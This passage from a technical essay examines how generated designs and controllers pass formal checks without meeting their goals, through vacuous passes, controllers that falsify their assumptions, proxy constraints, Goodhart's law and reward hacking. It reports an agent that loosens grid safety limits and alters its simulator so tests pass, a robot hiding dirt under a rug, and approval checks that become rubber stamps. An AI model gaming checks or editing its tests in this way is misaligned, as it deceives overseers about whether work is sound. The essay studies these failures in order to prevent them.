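Users who are still working out what they want cannot write scenarios in advance. For them, Foundry has GPT-5.5 propose a short sequence that breaks the invariant and ask whether the application should allow it. If the user says no, GPT-5.5 proposes a different sequence. If the user says yes, it proposes ways to repair the violation until the user accepts one. Classifying a sequence takes less effort than inventing one, but the user can only answer the questions GPT-5.5 asks. In one variant of the course system,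 it never asked what should happen when someone who is not registered in the forum enrolls in the course, and it wrongly chose to forbid this. Missing scenarios were the main cause of failure in 26 of the 72 runs that used proposed scenarios.

More questions did not always help. Cunha compared the ten-question session with the first ten questions of the longer session and found that an average of 7.5 matched. For one variant of the evidence links, the short session was more informative because the long one asked about long, similar sequences. The procedure also moves on as soon as the user accepts one repair, so it can't detect that a different order of actions would have been just as good.

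Three runs per condition are too few to estimate rates precisely, and Cunha judged by hand whether each design matched the intended one. The checks cover at most three entities of each type and ten steps. Raising the entity limit to four lengthened one check from 35 seconds to more than 12 minutes. A mistake in the translation to Alloy could also let a bad design pass, although Cunha inspected most of the final translations and found no mistakes.

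A newer language model may overfit less. When Cunha repeated the test of hand-written scenarios with Claude Fable 5, once per variant and without revisions, the model reached the intended design in all twelve variants, including the two where GPT-5.5 had overfitted. But a language model still has to guess when no scenario covers a design choice. GPT-5.5 sometimes guessed correctly, as in another variant of the course system, where it inferred from the other scenarios how to respond to an unregistered student.

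None of this makes the check dispensable. When Cunha wrote the twelve designs by hand, only three were correct at the first attempt.

### Constraints that never come into play

A candidate can satisfy a conditional constraint vacuously, as with the lift that nobody can call. "If $p$ then $q$" is true whenever the antecedent, $p$, is false, so any candidate in which $p$ never holds satisfies the constraint.

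The extreme case is a machine deadlocked in its starting state. It meets every safety property except those that its starting state already violates and those, such as deadlines, that it will violate by doing nothing. Such a machine normally fails a liveness property, but this depends on how the checker treats a halt. If the checker examines only infinite runs and the machine has none, every property passes, including liveness properties, because there is nothing to check. Foundry avoids this by letting a stuck system repeat its last state forever, as Lamport's definition does.

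A system that keeps running can also be safe without meeting its goal. Dolog and colleagues describe a session in which Claude used UPPAAL to build a controller for a storm-water pond. The controller was supposed to keep the water between 1.0 and 2.5 meters deep, and as high as possible on average, without overflowing. Under the learned controller, the pond overflowed in about 5.5% of 24-hour simulations, with a margin of error of 3.9 percentage points. A controller that set the outlet at random did no worse, overflowing in at most 5% of simulations. But it was what Dolog and colleagues call "safe by being empty", because it left the pond only 0.22 meters deep on average, compared with 1.32 meters for the learned controller.

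Hardware engineers ran into vacuous passes early. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) traces the problem to Beatty and Bryant, who called it "antecedent failure" in 1994. Beer and colleagues, who gave it its present name, found that about 20% of properties passed vacuously when engineers first checked a new hardware design. They also gave the definition on which most early detectors rest. Let $\varphi$ be a property that a system model $M$ satisfies, and let $\psi$ be a part of $\varphi$. Then $\varphi$ passes vacuously in $\psi$ if

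$$M \models \varphi[\psi \leftarrow x] \quad \text{for every formula } x,$$

where $\models$ means "satisfies" and $\varphi[\psi \leftarrow x]$ is $\varphi$ with $x$ in place of $\psi$. In other words, this part of the property could have been anything.

Nobody can try every $x$, but nobody needs to. If $\psi$ occurs only once in $\varphi$, it is enough to replace it with either *true* or *false*, whichever makes the property harder to satisfy. Take the lift again, with $\Diamond$ for "eventually":

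$$\Box(\text{call} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{open}).$$

Replacing $\Diamond\,\text{open}$ with *false* gives $\Box(\text{call} \rightarrow \text{false})$, which means no call ever comes. If the lift satisfies this too, the original property passed only because its antecedent never held. Replacing *call* with *true* gives $\Box\Diamond\,\text{open}$, which means the door keeps opening forever, whether or not anybody calls.

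The second replacement goes beyond antecedent failure. In *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (2003), Kupferman and Vardi strengthened the definition so that every part of a property has to affect the verdict. By their standard, a lift that stops at each floor all day satisfies the property vacuously because calls make no difference, even though it may serve its passengers well. In *Vacuity in practice*, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues point out that engineers do not regard every detected vacuity as a problem, and that checking for vacuity under some definitions takes a lot of computation.

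The cost comes from repeating the check. *LASA* (2025), a paper on using language models to write security properties for chips, gives the bound as

$$O\big(C_M(|\varphi|) \cdot |\varphi|\big),$$

where $|\varphi|$ is the length of the property and $C_M(|\varphi|)$ is the cost of checking a property of that length against $M$. This amounts to roughly one extra check for each part of the property. Simmonds, Davies and colleagues, in *Exploiting Resolution Proofs to Speed Up LTL Vacuity Detection for BMC*, call vacuity detection relatively expensive for this reason and look for ways to speed it up. For a small candidate that takes seconds to check, the price is low.

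Vacuity detection also produces an example run for a person to inspect. Suppose that the lift satisfies the original property but not "no call ever comes". The checker then returns a counterexample to the second statement, which is a run that contains a call. Since the original property holds in every run, the door must open later in this one. Kupferman and Vardi call such a run an "interesting witness". It is valuable in a generate, check and repair loop because a candidate that passes would otherwise produce no run to examine.

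A designer can also guard against a particular vacuous pass by requiring that the situation it depends on can occur. For example, a car that can never drive satisfies PAT-Agent's three requirements for the car. Adding a fourth, "the car can reach a state in which it drives with the owner inside", with VALID as the expected verdict, would exclude such a car. This requirement is weak, since a single run that reaches that state satisfies it.

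According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), commercial model checkers now include vacuity detection as a standard step, but the checks developers put on AI agents' work have no equivalent. These checks are mostly handwritten scripts and test suites, so an agent's work can pass a test that never exercised it. Formal tools do not remove the problem when a language model also writes the properties. In *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification*, Zheng, Imperial and colleagues (2026) warn that generated assertions and proofs can pass the available tools' checks without capturing everything the design should do.

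### Breaking the system on purpose

Vacuity detection keeps the system model fixed and changes the property, which *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* describes as applying mutations to the formula. An engineer can also keep the property fixed, introduce a fault into the system model, and see whether the check fails. Dolog and colleagues require this in UPPAAi, where a property is trusted only after it has failed on a deliberately broken variant of the model.

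Their main example is a conveyor belt that carries red and black boxes past a sensor. A piston should push the black boxes off the belt and let the red ones travel to the end. A user opened an existing system model and asked Claude whether it does this. UPPAAL found that a black box could reach the end. The controller had a single timer, which started when the sensor detected a black box and fired the piston 75 time units later. Boxes can follow each other at intervals of 10, so a second black box could restart the timer and let the first one slip past the piston. Claude gave each black box its own timer, and the new version satisfied the property that

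> whenever the system has come to rest, every black box is off the belt and every red box is at the end.

This property is a conditional, so a belt that never comes to rest would also satisfy it. Claude therefore reintroduced the fault. UPPAAL reported a violation both with one timer for three black boxes and with four timers for five, so the property can evidently detect the fault that prompted it.

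Dolog and colleagues conclude from these failures that the properties are not vacuous. The failures show this only for the broken variants, because the repaired belt is a different system model and might never come to rest even though the broken ones do. A separate check mostly resolves this problem. They used UPPAAL to confirm that the belt can reach the intended final state in every variant they examined. The stronger requirement that every box eventually gets sorted fails, because part of the system may idle forever.

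The session took 17 minutes and four user prompts. In the largest version, with eight black and three red boxes, UPPAAL stored 69,745 states. Claude argued that eight timers are always enough because no more than eight boxes fit on the belt, but Dolog and colleagues note that this is not a proof.

If a property still holds after a fault is added to the model, the property may be too weak, or the fault may not affect the behavior the property checks. In another session, Claude worked on Fischer's protocol, which uses timing to keep two processes from entering a critical section of code at the same time. Claude predicted that removing a time limit would break this protection. UPPAAL found that the protection still held because another condition imposed the same limit, although the system could now deadlock. Changing one comparison from "greater than" to "at least" did break the protection,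 as a six-step counterexample showed.

Mutation checks also do little to detect missing requirements. When Cunha deleted the reaction that retries newly labelled messages from the message queue, Foundry returned a three-step counterexample to the queue's invariant. The invariant therefore passes the mutation check, but it still accepts a design that strips the labels from sensitive messages.

### Controllers that make their assumptions false

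Few systems can do their job in every conceivable environment, so specifications contain assumptions. In reactive synthesis, a tool constructs a controller directly from a formula of the form

$$A \rightarrow G,$$

where $A$ describes what the environment will do and $G$ what the controller guarantees in return. The formula is false only if the environment keeps to $A$ and the controller fails to deliver $G$. A controller can therefore satisfy it by delivering $G$ or by making $A$ false. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a coach who promises to win a match as long as none of the players gets injured, and who then injures one in the last few minutes.

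A language model's candidate can do the same. The repaired lift in the generate, check and repair loop opened its door after every call, on the assumption that a moving lift always arrives. If a candidate has no *arrive* transition, a moving lift never arrives, so the assumption is false in every run that contains a call, and the candidate passes.

Researchers have studied this failure mainly for a class of formulas called GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1". These have the form

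$$\Big(\Box\alpha \wedge \bigwedge_{i=1}^{m} \Box\Diamond a_i\Big) \rightarrow \Big(\Box\gamma \wedge \bigwedge_{j=1}^{n} \Box\Diamond g_j\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is a safety rule for the environment and $\gamma$ is one for the controller. The environment must make each condition $a_i$ true infinitely often, and the controller must do the same for each $g_j$. The form is popular because it covers many practical specifications and a tool can solve it in time quadratic in the number of states. Synthesis from unrestricted temporal formulas is far harder.

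Bloem and colleagues give a small example with requests and grants. The first part of the assumption $A$ is that requests keep coming forever, and the second is that after each request the environment makes no new one until it receives a grant. The guarantee $G$ is that the controller grants each request in the next step. A controller that never grants anything still counts as correct. After the first request, the environment can either make another, which breaks the second part of $A$, or make no more, which breaks the first. Either way $A$ is false, so the formula $A \to G$ is true.

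GR(1) synthesis usually interprets the implication more strictly, requiring the controller to satisfy its own safety rules for at least as long as the environment satisfies its own. That rules out this controller, because it misses the first grant before the environment has violated any safety rule. But if the guarantee only requires that a grant *eventually* follow each request, there is no moment at which the controller has violated it, and the controller can still withhold grants forever.

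Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, show the failure in a working tool. Two robots share a maze with three columns and two rows. Walls separate the upper and lower cells in the left and right columns, so the robots can move between rows only through the middle column. The controlled robot must repeatedly visit the upper left and lower right corners. The assumption is that the other robot keeps visiting the lower left and upper right corners, and so will always eventually clear the passage. A sensible controller waits for the passage to clear, crosses, and waits again.

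The synthesis tool Slugs found a shorter solution. If the other robot moves to the upper row, the controlled robot goes to the lower left corner and stays there permanently. If the other robot hesitates at the start, the controlled robot parks in the middle passage. In both cases the other robot can no longer visit both of its corners, so the assumption is false and the specification is satisfied even though the controlled robot never completes its own round.

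Engineers have had this problem with physical machines. In *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016), an early controller sometimes stopped the forklift and never moved it again. The synthesis tool could label each transition with the part of the specification that produced it, and the engineers used these labels to find the cause and change the specification. This was manageable because the controller had only 80 states. They wrote that an automatic warning would have helped.

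Vacuity detection would give such a warning in the crudest cases. In the maze, an engineer could replace the robot's goals with *false* and the formula would still hold. However, the detector misses a controller that makes the assumption false in only some runs. For example, a request controller might read a switch when it starts, then answer every request if the switch is on and none if it is off. The runs with the switch on exercise the guarantee, so the property does not pass vacuously, even though the controller does nothing at one of the switch's two settings.

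### Repairs and their costs

Majumdar and colleagues add a requirement that they call non-conflictingness: whatever has happened so far, the environment must still have some way to satisfy its recurring assumptions. Let $L(f)$ be the set of runs that can occur under a controller $f$, let $L(A)$ be the set of runs in which those assumptions hold, and let $\mathrm{pfx}$ denote the finite beginnings of a set of runs. The requirement is

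$$\mathrm{pfx}(L(f)) = \mathrm{pfx}\big(L(f) \cap L(A)\big).$$

The robot in the lower left corner violates this, because no continuation from there lets the other robot reach both corners. The controller with the switch also violates it as soon as a request arrives with the switch off.

A designer cannot add this requirement to the list of guarantees, because it depends on which continuations are open at each point, and no GR(1) formula can express that about a single run. Majumdar and colleagues changed the algorithm instead. The usual algorithm finds the winning states with three nested loops, and it does not distinguish states from which the controller can reach its goal from states from which it can only block the environment. They added a fourth loop to separate these two kinds of state.

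The experiments compared the algorithms on mazes of different sizes. Each maze also had a version in which the other robot could jump over the controlled one, so blocking was impossible.

| Maze (columns × rows) | Blocking possible: usual algorithm | Blocking possible: new algorithm | Blocking impossible: usual algorithm | Blocking impossible: new algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 states, under 1 s | 46 states, under 1 s | 35 states, under 1 s | 50 states, under 1 s |
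| 3 × 10 | 34 states, under 1 s | 1,401 states, 8 s | 1,119 states, 1 s | 1,513 states, 13 s |
| 3 × 20 | 64 states, 21 s | 5,799 states, 201 s | 3,926 states, 37 s | 6,000 states, 163 s |
| 63 × 2 | 397 states, under 1 s | 14,259 states, 32 s | 4,938 states, 2 s | 15,465 states, 54 s |

The usual algorithm blocked wherever it could, which is why its controllers are so small. The two right-hand columns give a fairer comparison, since both algorithms solve the real task there. The new controllers have 1.4 to 3 times as many states, and on the three larger mazes they took 4 to 27 times as long to compute. In theory, computation time still grows with the square of the number of states, as it does for the usual algorithm.

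Testing a finished candidate is easier than synthesizing one. With a single recurring assumption $a$, non-conflictingness means that from every reachable state, some path leads to a state where $a$ holds. Some model checkers can decide this directly, so a generate-check-repair loop could include it as a constraint. UPPAAL can't decide it directly because its query language does not allow nested temporal operators.

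Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that the repair has its own weakness. It requires that the environment has *some* way to satisfy its assumptions, but the real environment may be unable to use it. In the maze, the non-conflicting controller moves its robot into the middle passage once the other robot is in the upper row, and waits there until the other robot reaches the upper right corner. If the other robot must first return to the lower left corner to recharge, the controlled robot blocks its way.

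A stricter approach, which Bloem and colleagues attribute to D'Ippolito and others, accepts only specifications whose assumptions the environment can satisfy whatever the controller does. A tool can test this before synthesis by swapping the roles of controller and environment. No controller can then break the assumptions, but the test also rejects harmless specifications. It would reject the maze, even though a good controller exists, because a robot in the passage can always block the other.

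Other methods treat the environment as a partner with its own goals. Assume-guarantee synthesis constructs both controllers together so that each works with any partner that meets its own specification. Sometimes no such pair exists, even though two particular controllers would work well together. Rational synthesis proposes a strategy to every component and relies on each to follow it because deviating would bring no benefit. This works only if the designer knows every component's goals and can communicate the strategies to them.

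Assumptions can also fail without the controller causing the failure. Bloem and colleagues imagine a flight control system that must work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When too many arrive, the assumption is false and $A \rightarrow G$ holds whatever the system does, so it may stop serving planes entirely. Robust synthesis addresses this by requiring that small violations of the assumptions lead to only small violations of the guarantees. This requires a measure of how large a violation is. For safety rules, one can count the steps at which a rule is broken, but this does not work for liveness, where a missing event might still occur later.

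Bloem and colleagues compared eleven approaches against four goals for a system: to be correct when the assumptions hold, to do as well as possible when they fail, to keep trying when success cannot be guaranteed, and to help the environment satisfy the assumptions. None met all four. The plain implication met only the first, and under it a system that ignores the extra planes and serves the rest is no better than one that shuts down.

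## Proxy constraints and the goals they stand for

Designers usually want an invariant because it serves some other goal. The invariant in Cunha's message queue was a proxy constraint, a checkable constraint that stands in for a goal that is hard to state. The goal was to protect sensitive content, but the designs that removed the Sensitive label satisfied the invariant without protecting it.

Designers use proxies because some goals are impossible to measure and others are impractical to check. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a service that recommends videos or posts. Its designers can easily measure advertising revenue, but the quality of engagement and the diversity of content are harder to measure, and the well-being of the community is extremely hard. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026)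 adds that human preferences are noisy and expensive to collect, and that properties such as truthfulness are hard to define with a simple algorithm. In other cases, designers can state the goal in words but not in the checker's logic, so they replace "passengers wait as little as possible", for example, with a deadline for each call.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, define the whole problem of AI alignment as the gap between the true objective and the proxy used for learning. They note that this gap can disappear when the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem and a sound proof checker decides success, because the test is then the same as the desired outcome. This exception does not cover a generate, check and repair loop, because its designers want a good system and not just a proof.

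### Goodhart's law for constraints

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people aim at it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this happens. In their formal model, somebody has a goal $G$ but can act only on a proxy $M$, and permits a state $s$ whenever

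$$M(s) \ge c$$

for some threshold $c$. This is already a constraint, although most discussions of the law are about scores.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting for a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. Suppose a team accepts only controllers with an estimated battery life of at least 12 hours. True battery life is normally distributed with a mean of 10 hours and a standard deviation of 1 hour, and the estimate adds an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and the same standard deviation. The controllers that pass then average 12.6 hours on the estimate and 11.3 hours in use. They are better than the rest, but many passed partly because the error raised their estimates. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this effect. The effect is predictable, though, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it apparently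 the easiest form of Goodhart to beat, by applying Bayes' rule. In this example, a controller estimated at 14 hours can be expected to last 12, so the team could raise its threshold to 14.

Raising the threshold works in this example because large errors are very rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of optimizing a measure further depends on how often the measure and the goal differ greatly. They call the law weak when further optimization doesn't help the goal and strong when it harms the goal. The law is more likely to hold when large discrepancies are frequent, because extreme values of the measure then come increasingly from error.

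In extremal Goodhart, the constraint pushes designs into a region where the proxy is no longer related to the goal as it was in ordinary cases. At the pedestrian crossing, a limit on the length of red lights is a reasonable proxy for a good flow of people and vehicles when timings are ordinary. But if the engineer tightened the limit to 4 seconds, every green would be too short for anybody to set off. *Embedded Agency* compares this to extrapolating beyond the data. The behavior changes sharply, often with little or no warning, so designers find it harder to anticipate than an error that grows steadily.

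Causal Goodhart arises when acting on the proxy changes how it relates to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant use the example of windmills, which slow the wind for one another. A planner might permit a windmill only where the average wind speed is at least 7 meters per second. Every site could meet this constraint in an accurate survey before construction, and the finished wind farm could still produce far less electricity than the planner expected.

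Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with different goals. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the British authorities paid for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect the money. Every breeder met the constraint for payment, which was to hand in a dead cobra. A language model that only drafts candidates does not necessarily have an incentive like the breeders', but training it to pass the check gives it one.

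One advantage of a constraint over a score is that a candidate gains nothing by exceeding the threshold, so the loop does not reward pushing the proxy to its extreme. Problems arise when candidates meet the threshold without meeting the intended goal, and when designers respond to bad results by tightening the same proxy.

### When a proxy can never mislead

A designer might hope for a proxy that never ranks two designs the wrong way round. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, show how rarely one exists. They work with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and its value is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards usually counting for less. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the values of policies under two reward functions. The pair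 is *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A pair of reward functions is unhackable if the two never rank any two policies in opposite orders. A tie under either reward does not count as a disagreement. Two kinds of pairs are unhackable but uninteresting. In one, a reward is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value. In the other, the rewards are equivalent, meaning they rank all the policies identically.

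In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because the kitchen's value can never outweigh a difference in the other two. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, since it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Ignoring differences in the rooms' values carries the same risk. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that assigns them equal value is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, that proxy is hackable, because the kitchen alone is worth more than the other two rooms together.

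Even the good proxies in this example work only if the robot must either clean a room or leave it. If it can also toss a coin to decide, the proxy that ignores the kitchen gives 0.5 to cleaning the attic half the time and 0 to cleaning only the kitchen, while the owner would value these at 0.5 and 1. The proxy's ranking of these two options is the reverse of the owner's, so the pair is now hackable.

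Skalse and colleagues' first theorem generalizes this. If the set of policies contains an open set (roughly, has some volume), then any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial are equivalent. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action in that state, so it is a linear function of those frequencies. Within a set that has volume, one can move a little in any direction. Unless the values under the two rewards increase in exactly the same direction, some small step raises one and lowers the other. The theorem still applies when only nearly optimal policies are considered, because these also form a set with volume.

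Their second theorem is more encouraging. They claim that for any finite set of policies, at least two of which act differently, and any reward, there is a second non-trivial reward that is not equivalent to the first and is unhackable with respect to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding that the policies' frequencies must not all lie on a single line. If they do, every non-trivial reward ranks the policies in one order or its exact reverse, so any two such rewards are either equivalent or hackable.

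Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict. One reversed pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if no training process would ever encounter that pair, and they stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The definition's strictness depends on which policies it covers. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies it to only two, a reference policy and the best policy under the repaired proxy, and can then prove the pair of rewards unhackable.

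### Pass or fail as a reward

A constraint set can be treated as a very coarse reward. Over a finite set of system models, let the proxy be 1 for a model in $\mathrm{Sat}(C)$ and 0 for any other, and let the true reward be the objective $J$. The proxy prefers one model to another only when the first passes and the second fails. The pair is therefore unhackable exactly when

$$\min_{m \in \mathrm{Sat}(C)} J(m) \;\ge\; \max_{m \notin \mathrm{Sat}(C)} J(m),$$

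provided that some models pass and some fail. Every model inside must be at least as good as every model outside. Only the definition carries over from reinforcement learning here, since the theorems rely on rewards that add up step by step.

Sufficiency depends only on how the models in $\mathrm{Sat}(C)$ compare with the threshold $t$. Suppose four system models have $J(A) = 90$, $J(B) = 60$, $J(C') = 40$ and $J(D) = 20$, and the designers set $t = 50$, accepting any model with $J \geq 50$.

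| Models that pass | Lowest $J$ inside | Highest $J$ outside | Unhackable? | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$, $B$ | 60 | 40 | yes | yes |
| $B$ | 60 | 90 | no | yes |
| $A$, $B$, $C'$ | 40 | 20 | yes | no |
| $A$, $C'$ | 40 | 60 | no | no |

The constraint set that admits only $B$ excludes the best model, so moving from $A$ to $B$ raises the proxy and lowers the objective. A designer who only needs an acceptable system can tolerate that, so in this respect sufficiency is a weaker requirement than unhackability. But the constraint set in the third row is unhackable and still insufficient. It rejects only the worst model, and the proxy gives all the others the same reward, so a loop could return $C'$ as easily as $A$.

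With more system models, the difference in numbers becomes large. Twenty models with different values of $J$ have 1,048,574 subsets that include some models and leave out others. Only 19 of these are unhackable, one for each place to cut the ranking in two. If ten of the models are acceptable, 1,023 subsets are sufficient. Designers who aim for sufficiency can therefore exclude good designs, as engineers do when they add a safety margin.

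### What happens to attributes the proxy omits

Whether a pair is hackable depends only on the order of the designs, so it doesn't measure how much the designers could lose. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell address this by adding assumptions. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, and utility rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point increasing one attribute requires decreasing another. An optimizer receives a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes and increases it as far as possible.

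If the optimizer settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the optimizer could lower one of them further and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy counts. How bad the final state is depends on how low the missing attributes can fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that utility eventually drops to any given level under two conditions. An omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and, for each utility level, the feasible states with at least that much utility must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, the second condition holds when each attribute gives diminishing returns on the resources it uses. Skalse and colleagues point out that the result does not apply to every environment.

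Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with the recommendation service. Its utility is the sum of four attributes (advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and well-being), whose squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose no attribute can go below 0, and the service starts with 3 each for revenue and engagement and 6 each for diversity and well-being, for a utility of 18. An optimizer whose proxy counts only revenue and engagement can first raise utility to 20, with all four attributes at 5. If it continues, revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each, the other two fall to 0, and utility drops to about 14.1. In their own simulation of this example, utility also rose and then fell, ending below its starting level whichever two attributes the proxy included.

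A constraint with a fixed threshold does less damage than an optimizer with no stopping point, but it cannot protect the omitted attributes either. In the same example, requiring revenue and engagement together to reach some minimum would still leave the other attributes unprotected.

| Minimum for revenue plus engagement | Lowest utility permitted | Highest utility permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 |
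| 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 12 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 14 | 14 | 16 |

A higher minimum raises the guaranteed level at first, but above 10 it starts to exclude the best states. No state satisfies a minimum above 14.1. If the designers will accept nothing below 16, no threshold on these two attributes is sufficient, and they need a constraint that includes diversity or well-being.

One remedy in the paper is to hold the omitted attributes at their starting values. The optimizer then leaves diversity and well-being at 6. It can raise utility only to 19.5, slightly below the best possible, but it can no longer do harm. This is a frame in Morgan's sense. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell warn that the remedy is hard to apply to a large and unknown set of attributes, which is the usual situation when designers omit something by accident.

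Their other remedy is to revise the proxy at regular intervals. At each step, the person includes in it the attributes that currently bring the most utility for the resources they use. This guarantees improvement as long as the optimizer wastes no resources and does not change the world too quickly between revisions. If it may waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off at once. Combining both remedies leads to the best possible state. At each step, the proxy covers the attribute that brings the most utility for its resources and the one that brings the least, and everything else stays fixed. All of this assumes that the person can tell how much each attribute currently matters.

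### Whether formal rules escape Goodhart's law

Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, argue that formal rules are much less vulnerable than learned rewards. Their example is a permission system that requires a person's approval before an AI agent runs a computer command. They say it avoids Goodhart's law because its specification is a formal rule, not a statistical stand-in for human preferences. They concede that an agent can also manipulate rules, but say that this produces observable violations, which people can fix within hours, while reward hacking is silent and reinforces itself.

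The trouble with this argument is that a candidate that meets a weak rule violates nothing. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) described agents gaming formal objectives with solutions that are "valid in some literal sense" but do not meet the designer's intent. In one example, a cleaning robot may think the office is clean if it closes its eyes. The constraint "the robot sees no dirt" would hold throughout, so a monitor would report no violations. GPT-5.5's label-removing designs also triggered no violations, and Cunha found the fault by reading them. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about verifiers that check only answers, which can give the same score to a valid argument and a fabricated one. A checkable reward can therefore have the same problem.

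Ng and colleagues' argument is stronger when the rule forbids exactly what people want to prevent. Their rule that no command runs without approval matches the goal if the goal is approval itself, and any breach is then both visible and harmful. But approval is only a proxy if the goal is to stop harmful commands. Someone who clicks "yes" two hundred times a day will sooner or later approve a harmful command without reading it, and the log will still show full compliance.

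Fixing faults quickly is valuable because each new rule binds every later candidate, but it helps only with faults that somebody has found. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, accept that designers can typically patch an objective to rule out any failure they have identified, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. They imagine an AI agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. Writing the two requirements as constraints, with a maximum number of outages, would not prevent either change.

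They also derive a lower bound on how much information about the designer's preferences a safe objective must contain. It is roughly the information needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of alternatives needed in case that outcome proves unattainable. The bound assumes that the optimizer is very capable and that learning the value of one outcome, or of one group of similar outcomes, reveals nothing about the others. Real preferences have more structure, so the bound probably overstates the difficulty. It also covers only objectives that judge outcomes, so it does not apply to Ng and colleagues' permission rule, which restricts actions directly.

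### Constraints aimed at known exploits

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tested what happens when a designer penalizes known exploits. A simulated robot moves around a five-by-five grid with four units of dirt and a bin. It can carry dirt to the bin one unit at a time or cover the dirt with a rug. A sensor counts the cells that look clean, so its count rises whether the robot covers dirt or picks it up. The true reward counts only deliveries to the bin.

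Before any training, Osei compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts, one that covered the dirt and one that delivered it. Their sensor readings were almost identical, at 24.0 and 23.9, but the first delivered nothing and the second delivered 3.6 units on average. A neural network trained for 500 episodes on the sensor's reward, with some guidance towards dirt and the bin, then learned to cover dirt and delivered nothing.

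Osei next penalized the robot by 2 each time it covered dirt, and by another 2 if it was still carrying dirt when the episode ended. The table compares the two trained robots.

| | Sensor reward only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Final sensor reading | 23 | 23 |
| Times the robot covered dirt | 2 | 0 |
| Units delivered, out of 4 | 0 | 2 |

The second robot stopped covering dirt, though the sensor alone could not have revealed the difference. The second exploit, picking up dirt without delivering it, did not disappear completely. Osei describes the final policy as leaving no dirt undelivered, but the reported cost for that run is still 1. Since the robot covered no dirt, that cost can only come from a unit it picked up and never delivered. The penalty alone also cannot explain the two deliveries, because the second robot trained for 800 episodes and half of each training batch came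 from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, the demonstrations gradually dropped out of the training data, and the robot's true performance fell back towards that of the first robot.

The most useful part of the paper for designers of constraints is an equation. In this grid, every unit of dirt that leaves the sensor's view has been covered, delivered, or picked up and kept. Over a whole episode, therefore,

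$$\text{gain on the sensor} = \text{units delivered} + \text{cost},$$

where the cost counts the units that the robot covered or kept. If a hard constraint limits the cost to $K$, the robot must deliver at least the sensor gain minus $K$. With $K = 0$ and a required gain of 4, the robot has to deliver all four units, so these two proxy constraints together are sufficient. Osei did not test this version and used a fixed penalty, which discourages the exploits without forbidding them. Osei reports that the equation held exactly for both robots, with gains of 2 and 3. However, both started from the same grid and ended at the same sensor reading, so their gains should have been equal, and at least one of the reported figures must be wrong. The proof does not depend on these figures.

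It depends on knowing every way dirt can leave the sensor's view. Osei built the grid and so could list them all. Suppose the robot could also push dirt behind the bin, out of the sensor's view. The gain would rise with no delivery and no cost, the equation would fail, and a robot that satisfied both constraints could leave the room dirty. The experiment therefore cannot show whether constraints aimed at known exploits help against unknown ones. It also used a single layout for training and testing, so even the known exploits might return in another room.

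### Testing against requirements the designer held back

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose a way to look for unknown gaps. They replace the single proxy with a large population of requirements, each with its own measure of loss $\ell$, its own distribution of situations $\mathcal{D}$ and its own acceptable level $\tau$. Training uses some of these, and the aim is to minimize the probability that the trained system $h$ violates a requirement drawn at random from the population $\mathcal{T}$:

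$$\Pr_{(\ell,\mathcal{D},\tau)\sim\mathcal{T}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\ell(h,x) > \tau\,\Big].$$

One example is a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. A system that predicts routine driving slightly better than another can have a lower average loss and still be catastrophically worse in rare emergencies. With separate thresholds for routine driving and emergencies, a better score on routine driving cannot compensate for hitting a pedestrian.

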